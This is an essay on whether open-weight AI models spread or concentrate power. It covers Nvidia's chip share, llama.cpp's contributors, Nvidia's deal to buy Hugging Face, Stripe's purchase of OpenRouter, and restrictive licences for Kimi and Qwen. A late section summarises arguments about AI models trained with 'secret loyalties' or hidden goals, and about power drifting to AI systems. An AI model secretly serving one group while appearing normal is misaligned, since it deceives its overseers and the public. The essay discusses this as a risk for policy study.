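Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023), and again in *Nature* (2024), that openness alone doesn't redistribute power in AI. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine a model, reuse it without training their own, and extend it to do new things. But training a comparable model takes data, labour and computing power that only a few large companies have. Serving a model to millions of people also takes computing power and a way to reach them. A start-up that builds on an open model therefore saves the cost of training but may still have to rent processors from one of the companies it hoped to compete with.

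The market for AI chips is still highly concentrated. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia receives 80 to 90 percent of all AI processor revenue, AMD about 7 percent and Intel 1.5 percent. Nvidia's share alone puts the concentration index at 6,400 or more (80 squared), far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

Open weights can also increase the share of customers' money that goes to computing. Suppose a host spends 60 cents on computing per million tokens and competition keeps its price at 65 cents. Computing then accounts for 92 percent of the price. If a closed developer had the same computing costs but charged $4, computing would account for only 15 percent. Nvidia earns the same amount per token in both cases, so it gains from the lower price only if people use more tokens or it can charge more for its chips.

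Nvidia has good reason to expect people to use more, and it promotes open models heavily. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Huang (2026), writes that the company has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face.

However, Nvidia's market share doesn't show that open weights gave it this power. ChatGPT and Claude also run on Nvidia's chips, so the company would be powerful even if every model were closed. Open weights may help its competitors, because AMD or Huawei can adapt Qwen to their own processors without asking Alibaba, whereas Anthropic decides which chips can run Claude. Some of Nvidia's competition also comes from developers of closed models. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that Google is developing specialised processors with Broadcom, and that AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with AI labs and cloud companies.

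Another reply is that people who run models at home choose from a wider range of chips. Lee and colleagues looked at downloads of llama.cpp versions made for particular hardware. Nvidia's version accounted for 24.3 percent, Apple's for 8.7, Huawei's for 6.3, AMD's for 5.5, Intel's for 4.5 and Qualcomm's for 0.5. These add up to 49.8 percent, and the rest were presumably versions that work on several makers' chips. Among downloads for one maker's chips, Nvidia's share was:

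24.3 ÷ 49.8 ≈ 49 percent

The concentration index for these six companies is about 3,050, less than half the figure for AI processors as a whole. Downloads are a rough measure, because one person may download every new version and another may get llama.cpp as part of LM Studio. They still suggest that Nvidia has much less control over home users than over hosts.

Widder and colleagues could answer that the best open models need a server and that nobody can train the next one on a laptop. Widder also co-wrote the llama.cpp study, which argues that a few companies gain control over local inference too.

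### Who writes llama.cpp

The programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA model on ordinary computers. Meta's own code needed an Nvidia graphics card, and a powerful one cost at least $1,599. Gerganov used the main processor and ordinary memory instead, and stored the weights at 4-bit precision so that a model with 7 billion weights would fit. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware and 104 families of models.

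Lee and colleagues analysed all 7,681 code contributions that the project had accepted by then. They used the files each one changed to determine whether it concerned a chip, a model or something else. To find out whom a contributor worked for, they checked membership of the project's GitHub organisation, then the person's email address and the employer on their profile. They also read company announcements, blogs and developers' discussions to understand why companies took part.

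Individual contributors wrote about 65 percent of the accepted contributions in the project's first quarters and about 30 percent by 2026, as the share from companies and the core team grew. If the total number of contributions per quarter grew more than 2.2-fold (65 ÷ 30), individuals contributed more than before despite their smaller share. The companies' share may be an undercount, since it excludes employees who list no employer.

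The companies that make open models did little of the work on model support. Lee and colleagues examined 69 model families with at least five contributions each. For at least half of these families, the model's own maker wrote none of the contributions, and makers wrote 6.7 percent of the total. The core team wrote 34.4 percent, and people with no known employer wrote 30.2 percent. Only seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Tencent, contributed to model support. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not, although Chinese companies had made more of the supported designs (36) than American technology giants (18) or universities (20).

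The novelist with a new Qwen model may therefore have to wait until a volunteer or a Hugging Face employee finds time to add support for it. But Alibaba may have left this work to others because they did it quickly. The median model family needed five contributions, compared with 40 for the median hardware backend. Lee and colleagues cite the 40 contributions as evidence that chip makers do more than model makers, but the figure includes everyone's work on a backend. It shows that chips take more effort to support than models, but it is weak evidence of who does the work.

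### How chip makers compete inside shared code

CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for programming its chips, has the best support in llama.cpp, with about 800 contributions. Apple's system comes second with about 420. Nvidia wrote little of the CUDA code. The core team wrote much of it, and the most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who contributed in a personal capacity.

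AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics cards, added small files that replace Nvidia's CUDA commands with equivalents for their own chips, so an improvement to the CUDA code can also speed up their cards. This works only because the code is open, and it lets smaller chip makers benefit from the support that Nvidia's popularity has attracted.

Nvidia also became a major contributor to llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, an open standard for programming graphics cards from any maker. Its share of the Vulkan work rose from almost nothing before late 2024 to about half by 2026. One contribution added support for an extension that works only on Nvidia's chips, and another developer immediately asked whether a version for all makers could follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia is steering the open alternative towards its own hardware.

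An optional extension doesn't make AMD cards any slower, and some of Nvidia's other changes may help every card. But the extension can give buyers a reason to choose Nvidia. If an AMD card and an Nvidia card both produce 50 tokens per second, and the extension raises the Nvidia card's speed to 70, someone choosing between them has a new reason to buy the Nvidia card. Nvidia's work here is on one program's Vulkan code, which gives it no control over the Vulkan standard.

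### Why the core team joined Hugging Face

In June 2023 Gerganov founded ggml.ai, a company to support the work, with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In return, they received the right to shares at the price later investors paid, without the usual discount or price cap. These terms were generous to Gerganov, but the company still had no clear source of lasting income. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face.

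Hugging Face's staff had already written the script that converts its files to GGUF and the feature that lets llama.cpp download a model straight from the Hugging Face website. Lee and colleagues argue that the company can become powerful without closing anything. It earns money from business customers and benefits from being the place where people find, convert and download models. Lee and colleagues compare the company to an "obligatory passage point", a sociologist's term for something that people must go through to reach their different goals.

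They conclude that llama.cpp lets more people take part in AI, because anyone with a suitable computer can run a model and any programmer can add support for a new one. But control moves to the chip makers, the core team and the website that distributes the models. These three can decide which models work first, which chips run them fastest and where the software looks for them.

### What control of the defaults is worth

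llama.cpp's licence sets a limit on that control. Anyone may copy the code, change it and sell the result. If Hugging Face made llama.cpp reject files from other websites, a programmer could remove the restriction and publish a new version, called a fork, the same day. Older copies would also keep working. Anthropic's customers have no such option with Claude, so whoever controls llama.cpp has far less power over its users than a closed developer has over its customers.

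A fork of llama.cpp costs little as long as its makers can copy improvements from the original. If the original closed or went in a different direction, the fork would need its own maintainers. Llama.cpp accepted about 210 contributions a month over its first three years, and somebody had to review each one. Ten engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. AMD, Apple and Intel could all afford this, and each would have a reason to pay if llama.cpp stopped working well on its chips.

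This threat works best against obvious abuse. If the core team took three weeks longer to review AMD's contributions than Nvidia's, AMD would be annoyed but probably wouldn't start a rival project. It would also have to persuade Ollama and LM Studio to switch to that project, and most home users would never hear of the dispute. Whoever sets the defaults can therefore influence the many people who never change them, even without the power to force anyone.

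Even a small influence can be worth a lot of money. OpenRouter (2026) reports that it processes more than 10 trillion tokens a day. Suppose it sent a tenth of them to a favoured host that charged 50 cents per million:

1,000,000 million tokens × $0.50 = $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year

This could happen without any customer paying more. If several hosts offered the same model at the same price, a programmer might not notice which one had handled a request.

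### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Lee and colleagues attribute much of Hugging Face's influence to its neutrality. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which compete with one another but could all use a website that none of them owned. According to a January 2026 *Financial Times* article that Lee and colleagues cite, Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it didn't want one dominant investor.

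On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang writes that Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue had approached him. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, which implies revenue of about $150 million a year. Some of the price is for the staff and for future growth, since more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site. Nvidia may also expect to sell more chips. If it makes a profit of $12,500 on a processor that sells for $25,000, it would have to sell about a million extra ones to recover the price that way:

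12,930 million ÷ 12,500 ≈ 1.03 million

Huang promises that developers will still be able to choose their models, software, cloud companies and chips, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. These promises would rule out the worst abuses. But Nvidia could keep all of them and still favour its own products, for example by listing its own models first, testing new releases on its own chips before anyone else's, or making its own cloud service the default.

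The sale also changes how to read the llama.cpp study, which covers contributions only up to March 2026. Nvidia was then one contributor among many, and the core team worked for a company that depended on good relations with all chip makers. After the sale, AMD's largest competitor would employ the people who review AMD's contributions and those who maintain much of the CUDA code that AMD and Moore Threads rely on.

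Nothing would change for a novelist who has already downloaded a model and llama.cpp. But in a few years, new models may run well at home only on Nvidia's cards, which would make a replacement computer more expensive.

### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced in August 2026 that it would buy OpenRouter but didn't disclose the price. Dina's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. A few months earlier, investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. Stripe announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

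A router can weaken the companies whose models it sells. One router offers more than 400 models from over 80 suppliers through a single interface, so a programmer can replace Claude with Kimi without signing a new contract or rewriting much code. Open models benefit most, because the router can also choose the cheapest of several companies hosting the same model. But when customers leave the choice to the router, it decides which supplier gets their business.

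OpenRouter promises to treat all models equally and to base its decisions only on what is best for the user. Stripe, its new owner, has less reason to break that promise than Nvidia has with Hugging Face, because Stripe's main business is neither models nor chips. In *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, Albergotti (2026) expects routing to become a cheap, interchangeable service. He thinks this would suit Stripe, which can earn money from its wider relationship with customers instead of from each request.

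Stripe could still have a conflict of interest. It handles pricing, billing and payments for businesses that sell AI products, and now helps businesses choose which AI to buy. A host that used Stripe for its payments might hope for better treatment from the router. Stripe would also learn how much a small software firm earns from an AI product and spends on the underlying model, which could help Stripe decide how much to charge the firm.

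The firm could leave OpenRouter fairly easily. Vercel offers a similar service, and Ramp, which helps businesses manage spending, launched another on the day Stripe announced its purchase of OpenRouter, according to Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026). A firm can also buy directly from a host. OpenRouter is harder to replace than its software alone would be, because it brings many customers and suppliers together, but it has no equivalent of Nvidia's hold on data centres.

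### Portable formats and duties for model makers

Lee and colleagues want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection and competition agency, to investigate how much local inference depends on Hugging Face. The FTC can order companies to supply information even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It could find out how many people download models through llama.cpp's default settings and which backends contain code for only one company's chips.

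Such a report would help, because the evidence so far comes mainly from counting code contributions. The report alone wouldn't make files more portable. GGUF is already an open format that any programmer can write software to read. Dependence comes from the tools used with the format, such as a script written for files in Hugging Face's layout. Developers could reduce this dependence by making llama.cpp equally easy to use with other websites, which is a small programming job if the core team agrees to it.

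They also propose requiring developers of models above a certain size to supply conversion scripts and a tested version for at least one kind of chip other than Nvidia's. Large companies could easily do this, since the median model family in llama.cpp needed only five contributions. But a high size threshold would miss the models that matter most here. It would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which doesn't run on a home computer, and exempt Qwen4-35B-A3B, which does. A low threshold would include volunteers and universities, some of whom might stop releasing models. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against Chinese developers, who make many of the models people run at home.

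### Public money for maintainers

Public funding more directly addresses the reason the core team joined Hugging Face. The US National Science Foundation already has a programme that pays organisations to maintain open-source software, and Lee and colleagues want it to also cover inference software and conversion tools. The ten engineers in the earlier example would cost $3 million a year, less than 0.025% of what Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

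Money alone might not keep the project independent. A public body would have to compete with Nvidia's salaries, and a later government could cancel the grant. Critics of an American plan for public AI computing have warned that such projects can come to depend on the large companies they are supposed to counterbalance. The grant would probably do more good if it went to an independent foundation that owned the project's name and main code repository, because maintainers could then change employers without taking control of the project with them. The grant could also pay for a fork if Nvidia began to favour its own chips.

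### Competition law

Competition law is the only one of these remedies that could stop Nvidia from owning Hugging Face. Stan reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to harm competitors. The department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has lasted for years. According to 鲍, officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its other products. An investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and this investigation may not lead to a lawsuit.

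The timing matters because a merger is easier to stop than to undo. Companies can also gain control without a merger. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its top executives. The department has been examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a review. If regulators blocked the purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia could still offer jobs to llama.cpp's core team.

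The department could instead allow the purchase with conditions. It could turn Huang's promises into legal duties, require Hugging Face to give all chip makers the same information at the same time, and make Nvidia transfer llama.cpp to an independent foundation. These conditions would be a small burden on Nvidia if it intends to keep the site neutral. They would protect people who run models at home much better than people who use hosts, because Nvidia would still supply most of the processors in data centres.

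## Who makes open models, and on what terms

People who run open models depend on chip makers, websites and the companies that train the models. By 2026, most of the best open models came from China, and some of their makers had begun to ask large hosts for a share of the revenue. A maker can't change the terms of a model that people have already downloaded, but it can decide not to release the next one.

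### Whose models people download

The broadest evidence on who supplies open models comes from the study of Hugging Face by Longpre and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company. They used its download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 percent of the total.

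Downloads are a rough measure of use. A host may download Kimi once and serve thousands of customers, while a hobbyist may download ten models and hardly use them. Automated downloads also inflate the figures for old models, as when vLLM, a program for running models on servers, downloads one outdated model in its routine tests. To limit this, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old, which also excludes older models that people still like.

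Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. They first lost share to volunteers, many of whom adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw in particular styles. The table shows how each kind of developer's share changed, based on the most popular models.

| Developer | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
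| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Chinese companies came next. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from China accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads and those from the United States for 15.8 percent. Another 57.6 percent went to models from individual users and international groups, which the study didn't assign to any country, so the true national shares could be quite different.

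The study covers every kind of model on the site. Text-generation models accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, and much of the rise of individual developers came from image generation. The study is therefore weaker evidence that individuals have gained power over the models people use for writing and programming.

The results also depend on who gets credit for an adapted model. In the year to August 2025, the largest single share, 16.4 percent, went to a community that repackages other developers' models for the application LM Studio. DeepSeek had 9.6 percent and Qwen 4.6 percent. Suppose half of the repackaged models came from DeepSeek and half from Qwen. If the original makers got the credit, their combined share would be:

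9.6 + 4.6 + 16.4 = 30.6 percent, instead of 14.2 percent

Both ways of counting are reasonable. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that repackagers increasingly determine which models ordinary developers can use in practice. But repackagers depend on others to train better models, so crediting the original maker is the better guide to who controls future models.

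Models with available training data received 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 but 39 percent in 2025, probably partly because people now download different kinds of models. Up to 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were for models that sort or search text or images, and developers of chatbots and coding models have more to lose by revealing their data. None of 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026 came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so an author who suspects that an open model was trained on her novels usually can't check.

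### Why companies give away expensive models

A company may give away a model to sell more of a complement, meaning something people buy alongside it. A firm that pays nothing for a model can spend more of its budget on computing, and much of that money reaches Nvidia. Nvidia would lose this reason to release models if people ran them on its competitors' chips. Huawei already supports Kimi K3.1 Pro on two of its own systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

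Free models also help companies that have fallen behind win users. A programmer has little reason to pay an unfamiliar company for a weaker model but may well try a free one. TMTPost's *免费的代价* describes how Chinese developers used open weights and low prices to reach customers abroad. By mid-2026 their models processed over 60 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, but the revenue went to whoever ran the servers. A company might stop releasing its models for free once they are good enough to sell, or once investors want income more than users. Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, so it now has to show it can earn a steady income.

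Zhipu AI gives away models partly to attract customers to its own hosting. In August 2026 it put a model on OpenRouter for free under the name Ox Alpha, without revealing who had made it. More than 500,000 people used the model before Zhipu identified it six days later as GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights. According to TMTPost, Zhipu's API and developer platform brought in 86.5 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

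This strategy works only while enough customers prefer the maker's own service. If other hosts ran GLM for less, Zhipu would pay for the training and they would get the business. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that other hosts couldn't match his company's costs. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's price rise in August has since made it easier for other hosts to compete.

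Governments may support open models to make their countries less dependent on foreign companies or to gain influence abroad. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, according to Mozilla. HUMAIN, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned an Arabic model from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax made it by further training its own M3 model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

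It is harder to tell how far national policy explains Chinese releases. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026) presents American interest in Kimi as a sign that Washington's pressure on Chinese AI is failing. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so the article shows that officials like the publicity, but not that they fund Kimi. A government could end its support if it needed the money elsewhere or decided that open models helped its rivals more than its own companies.

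### Meta's changes of course

Meta changed its policy on open weights twice in 2026. Its Llama models had been among the best-known open models, but critics claimed that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* reports that the first model from the reorganised labs, Muse Spark, was closed. Developers who had built projects on Llama could keep their copies but could no longer count on Meta to release a better open model.

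Meta then partly reversed this decision. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026)). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out three weeks later, Meta wouldn't say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

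On October 15 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promises people the freedom to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. Meta's home set-up is two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each.

In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Days before its release, Meta had introduced a much stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Meta therefore sells its newest model and gives away an older one, which wins users without costing it many sales. Meta would have less reason to keep doing this if customers found the free model good enough and stopped paying for Muse Wonder.

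### American and Chinese open models

The leading makers of open models changed within about two years. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline that lists four key open models from 2023, all made by Meta or the French company Mistral. Of the six from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came from outside China. The selection is one researcher's, but it fits the shift in downloads.

American companies began to catch up in October 2026. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, by Lambert's count. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank by about half. On Raschka's measure, the best American open model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was still 84 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

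A software firm that wants to avoid Chinese models has a reasonable, though somewhat weaker, alternative. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese models are usually released earlier. If this continues, American makers could regain many users before they match Kimi.

### What the 2026 licences require

Makers of open models have begun to charge companies that host the models instead of ordinary users. Software companies began restricting hosts earlier. Since 2018, MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have all tightened their licences because cloud companies were selling services based on their free code.

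In 2025, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (clause quoted in full in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Internal use is exempt. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same condition and exemption.

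The table compares this with other licences, mostly as Huxiu describes them. It shows how each licence would apply to a host with $19 million in annual revenue, all from selling model access, and to a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue that is about to offer the model for the first time.

| Model | Condition for selling access | Host with $19 million | Cloud company with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
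| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Agreement needed above $20 million in total company revenue | Free to sell | Needs an agreement first |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Agreement needed above $50 million in total company revenue | Free to sell | Needs an agreement first |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Permission needed at any revenue | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| MiniMax M3 | Authorisation needed above $20 million a year from the product itself | Must label the product and notify MiniMax | The same, until the product earns $20 million |
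| Muse Spark Open | Separate licence needed above $20 million a month in total company revenue | Must display "Built with Muse" | Needs a licence first |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | None beyond the standard MIT licence | Free to sell | Free to sell |

Moonshot's condition depends on the size of the company, not on how much it earns from Kimi. The cloud company needs an agreement before it sells any access to Kimi, while the smaller host could earn its entire $19 million from Kimi and owe nothing.

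Crossing the threshold could be expensive for that host. Suppose its revenue grows to $21 million, half of it from Kimi, and Moonshot asks for 30 percent of the Kimi revenue, the highest share it has reportedly sought:

0.30 × $10.5 million = $3.15 million

The host would pay $3.15 million a year after increasing its revenue by only $2 million. Since the licence doesn't set the share, the host could negotiate a lower one, or it could stop selling Kimi.

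Few independent Chinese hosts are near the $20 million threshold. The largest, SiliconFlow, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. But the newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. The clause is therefore aimed mainly at large cloud companies, including American ones.

Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max also cover companies that build programs for coding and office work, and the licence gives Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, as an example. Cursor would almost certainly need Alibaba's agreement to build its next model on Qwen3.8-Max, because its revenue is presumably well above the $50 million threshold, given that SpaceX has agreed a price of $60 billion for the company. A small firm could build a similar tool without asking, and the condition does not apply to translation tools. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B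 has a standard Apache 2.0 licence without such limits, so they would not affect a novelist or programmer who runs that model at home.

Competition between makers limits how strict these licences can become. In April 2026, MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Two months later it released M3 on much looser terms, and at least one user thanked the company for listening to complaints about M2.7. Huxiu observes that a restrictive licence puts a maker at a disadvantage when developers can get a similar model under the MIT licence. DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under that licence on the same day it announced its August price rise.

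It is also unclear how well makers can enforce their terms. Lambert writes that almost nobody obeys the requirement to display a model's name and that no court has tested Meta's licence. He expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Large cloud companies are probably the most likely to comply, because they sell the model publicly and have the most to lose in a lawsuit.

### How revenue sharing affects the price

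Moonshot has already signed some revenue-sharing deals. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft announced one in July 2026, and the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement. DigitalOcean's chief executive said the agreement includes help running the model and early access to the next one.

In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One obstacle is how to count the revenue. A large customer may buy Kimi as part of a discounted contract worth tens of millions of dollars that also covers storage and other models. If the cloud company values the Kimi part at $1 million and Moonshot values it at $3 million, a 30 percent share comes to either $300,000 or $900,000. Moonshot would also want to check how many tokens the cloud company had sold, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

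A revenue share raises the lowest price at which a host can cover its costs:

lowest price = computing cost ÷ (1 − maker's share)

A host that spends 60 cents on computing per million tokens can sell them for 60 cents without a loss. If it has to give the model's maker 30 percent of its revenue, it must charge at least 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 86 cents. Competition between hosts still limits their profits, but customers pay more and the difference goes to the maker.

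Early prices for Kimi K3 suggest this may already matter. When Moonshot released the weights, seven companies offered the model on OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* calls this surprising, because hosts have different costs and could set their own prices, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had told them what to charge. They may simply have copied Moonshot's price while few of them had enough processors to run such a large model.

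A host that pays Moonshot 30 percent still has more freedom than a company that resells Claude, because it runs Kimi on its own machines, can adapt it, and can replace it with DeepSeek V4-Pro if Moonshot asks for too much. Moonshot therefore keeps some of the pricing power that open weights would otherwise have removed, but only while its model is clearly better than those with freer licences.

### What a maker can take back

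If Moonshot writes a stricter licence for its next model, people who already have Kimi K3 can keep using it under the old terms. The company could still delay the next model, keep it closed or never make it.

Moonshot already delays its releases a little. It sold Kimi K3 only through its own service from July 16 to July 27, 2026. It did the same with K3.1 Pro from October 23 to November 4, the date it had promised in advance, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. If Moonshot had waited 90 days instead of 12, the lag would have been:

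64 + (90 − 12) = 142 days

A longer delay would let Moonshot sell its newest model without competition from other hosts while still calling it open. Alibaba has gone further. Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that the company has increasingly released some models first, or only, through its own API.

If nobody released a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year, Kimi's lag would grow from 93 days, as of December 3, 2026, to 458. A novelist who is happy with a local model could ignore this. A software firm would find it harder to ignore, since its competitors could use newer closed models to finish larger jobs with less supervision. Cursor trained an earlier version of Kimi further, but few firms could afford to make up for a year of progress that way.

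One company's withdrawal would matter much less if others continued. Suppose there are five important makers, four in China and one in the United States, and each has a 50 percent chance of ending its open releases within a few years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

But Chinese makers might not decide independently. If there is also a 10 percent chance that Beijing stops all four at once, the total becomes:

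0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.03 ≈ 8 percent

The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate the risk of having so many makers in one country. A single decision by the Chinese government could remove most of the best open models, and an American ban on Chinese models could do the same for firms in the United States. Adding another strong American or European maker would reduce this risk more than adding a fifth Chinese one.

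Alderson worries that AI prices would rise if open releases ended. He compares open models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to cut prices and work on better treatments. Without that competition, he argues, a handful of AI companies could charge much closer to the most customers would pay, and he would pay ten times today's prices. His argument depends on those companies not competing hard with one another. But OpenAI already sells GPT-6.1 Sol at Kimi's list price, and Alderson admits that cheaper hardware might let new companies train models that are good enough.

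When Alderson wrote in June 2026, Meta had stopped releasing the weights of its new models. Meta returned to open weights within two months, but the licences for Kimi and Qwen became stricter, as he had feared. Kaffee and Longpre argue that the lead in open models can pass from one maker to another within a single generation. A firm can prepare for such changes by testing its work on models from at least two makers and keeping its own copy of the weights it relies on.

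## What open models leave in the hands of the leading developers

Open models give everyone roughly what the leading developers were selling a few months earlier. The leading developers keep control of their newest models, including those they haven't released, and have far more processors than their customers. Both add to their strategic power over rivals and governments. Open weights limit that advantage, but they also give dangerous abilities to people whose access no company can revoke.

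### How a small group could escape control

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. These people can refuse, resign or warn others, so their leaders have to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workers could remove the need for so many people, so that a few people with the strongest systems could do what now takes an army or a large company. 80,000 Hours ranks such concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems.

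Competition might not restrain a leading developer. If its AI could do AI research, each model would help build the next one faster, and rivals might never catch up. Elections might not restrain the developer either. Governments now depend on taxes from workers, which gives them a selfish reason to keep workers healthy and content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please the companies, and workers would have no labour to withhold in a strike.

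The law depends on people to enforce it, but AI systems might obey whoever trained them instead of the law. 80,000 Hours describes "secret loyalties", in which a developer trains a model to behave normally while it secretly serves one person or group. If a government used such models in its armed forces, that person or group could use them to seize power. Researchers have trained models with hidden goals, though so far these goals have been basic and easy to detect.

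People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours calls this gradual disempowerment, after a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that power might end up with AI systems themselves. Open weights offer little protection against this. If a thousand firms each replace their staff with open models, workers lose as much bargaining power as if the firms had all used a closed one.

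80,000 Hours acknowledges that much of this is speculative. AI may not speed up AI research much, and competition may keep strong models available to the public. Only a few dozen people study the problem. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study from the research group Forethought, so the article and the study aren't independent evidence.

80,000 Hours doesn't mention open weights among its remedies. It recommends that developers share the best AI abilities widely where this is safe, and with auditors and legislators where it isn't. Open models can help with the wide sharing. A journalist who runs one has an adviser that the leading developers can't switch off or quietly bias. Researchers can also search downloaded weights for signs of a secret loyalty, and Tse and colleagues point out that some research into how models work requires direct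 access to the weights. But researchers can search only open models this way, and the strongest model, where a secret loyalty would be most dangerous, is usually closed.

### What a four-month lag is worth

The protection that an open model gives depends partly on how far it trails the best closed one. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. If open models follow the same path as closed ones a few months later, closed models can complete tasks that are longer by this factor:

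ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

For a lag of four months, this gives:

2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2

If the best closed model could complete a 24-hour task, the best open one could complete an 11-hour task. The table applies the formula to several lags described earlier.

| Open model | Lag | How much longer the closed model's tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 times |
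| Best open model, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Best open model for cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.9 times |
| Small model on a home computer | At least 10 months | At least 6.9 times |

These ratios are rough, because the lags come from different tests and METR mostly measures software tasks. A lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the doubling time fell to two months, a four-month lag would mean that the leading models could complete tasks four times as long as open models could.

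A novelist who redrafts one chapter at a time gives the model short jobs and reads each result before going on, so a model that can work alone for 24 hours is little more useful to them than one that can work alone for 11. A newer model might write better prose, but task length doesn't measure that.

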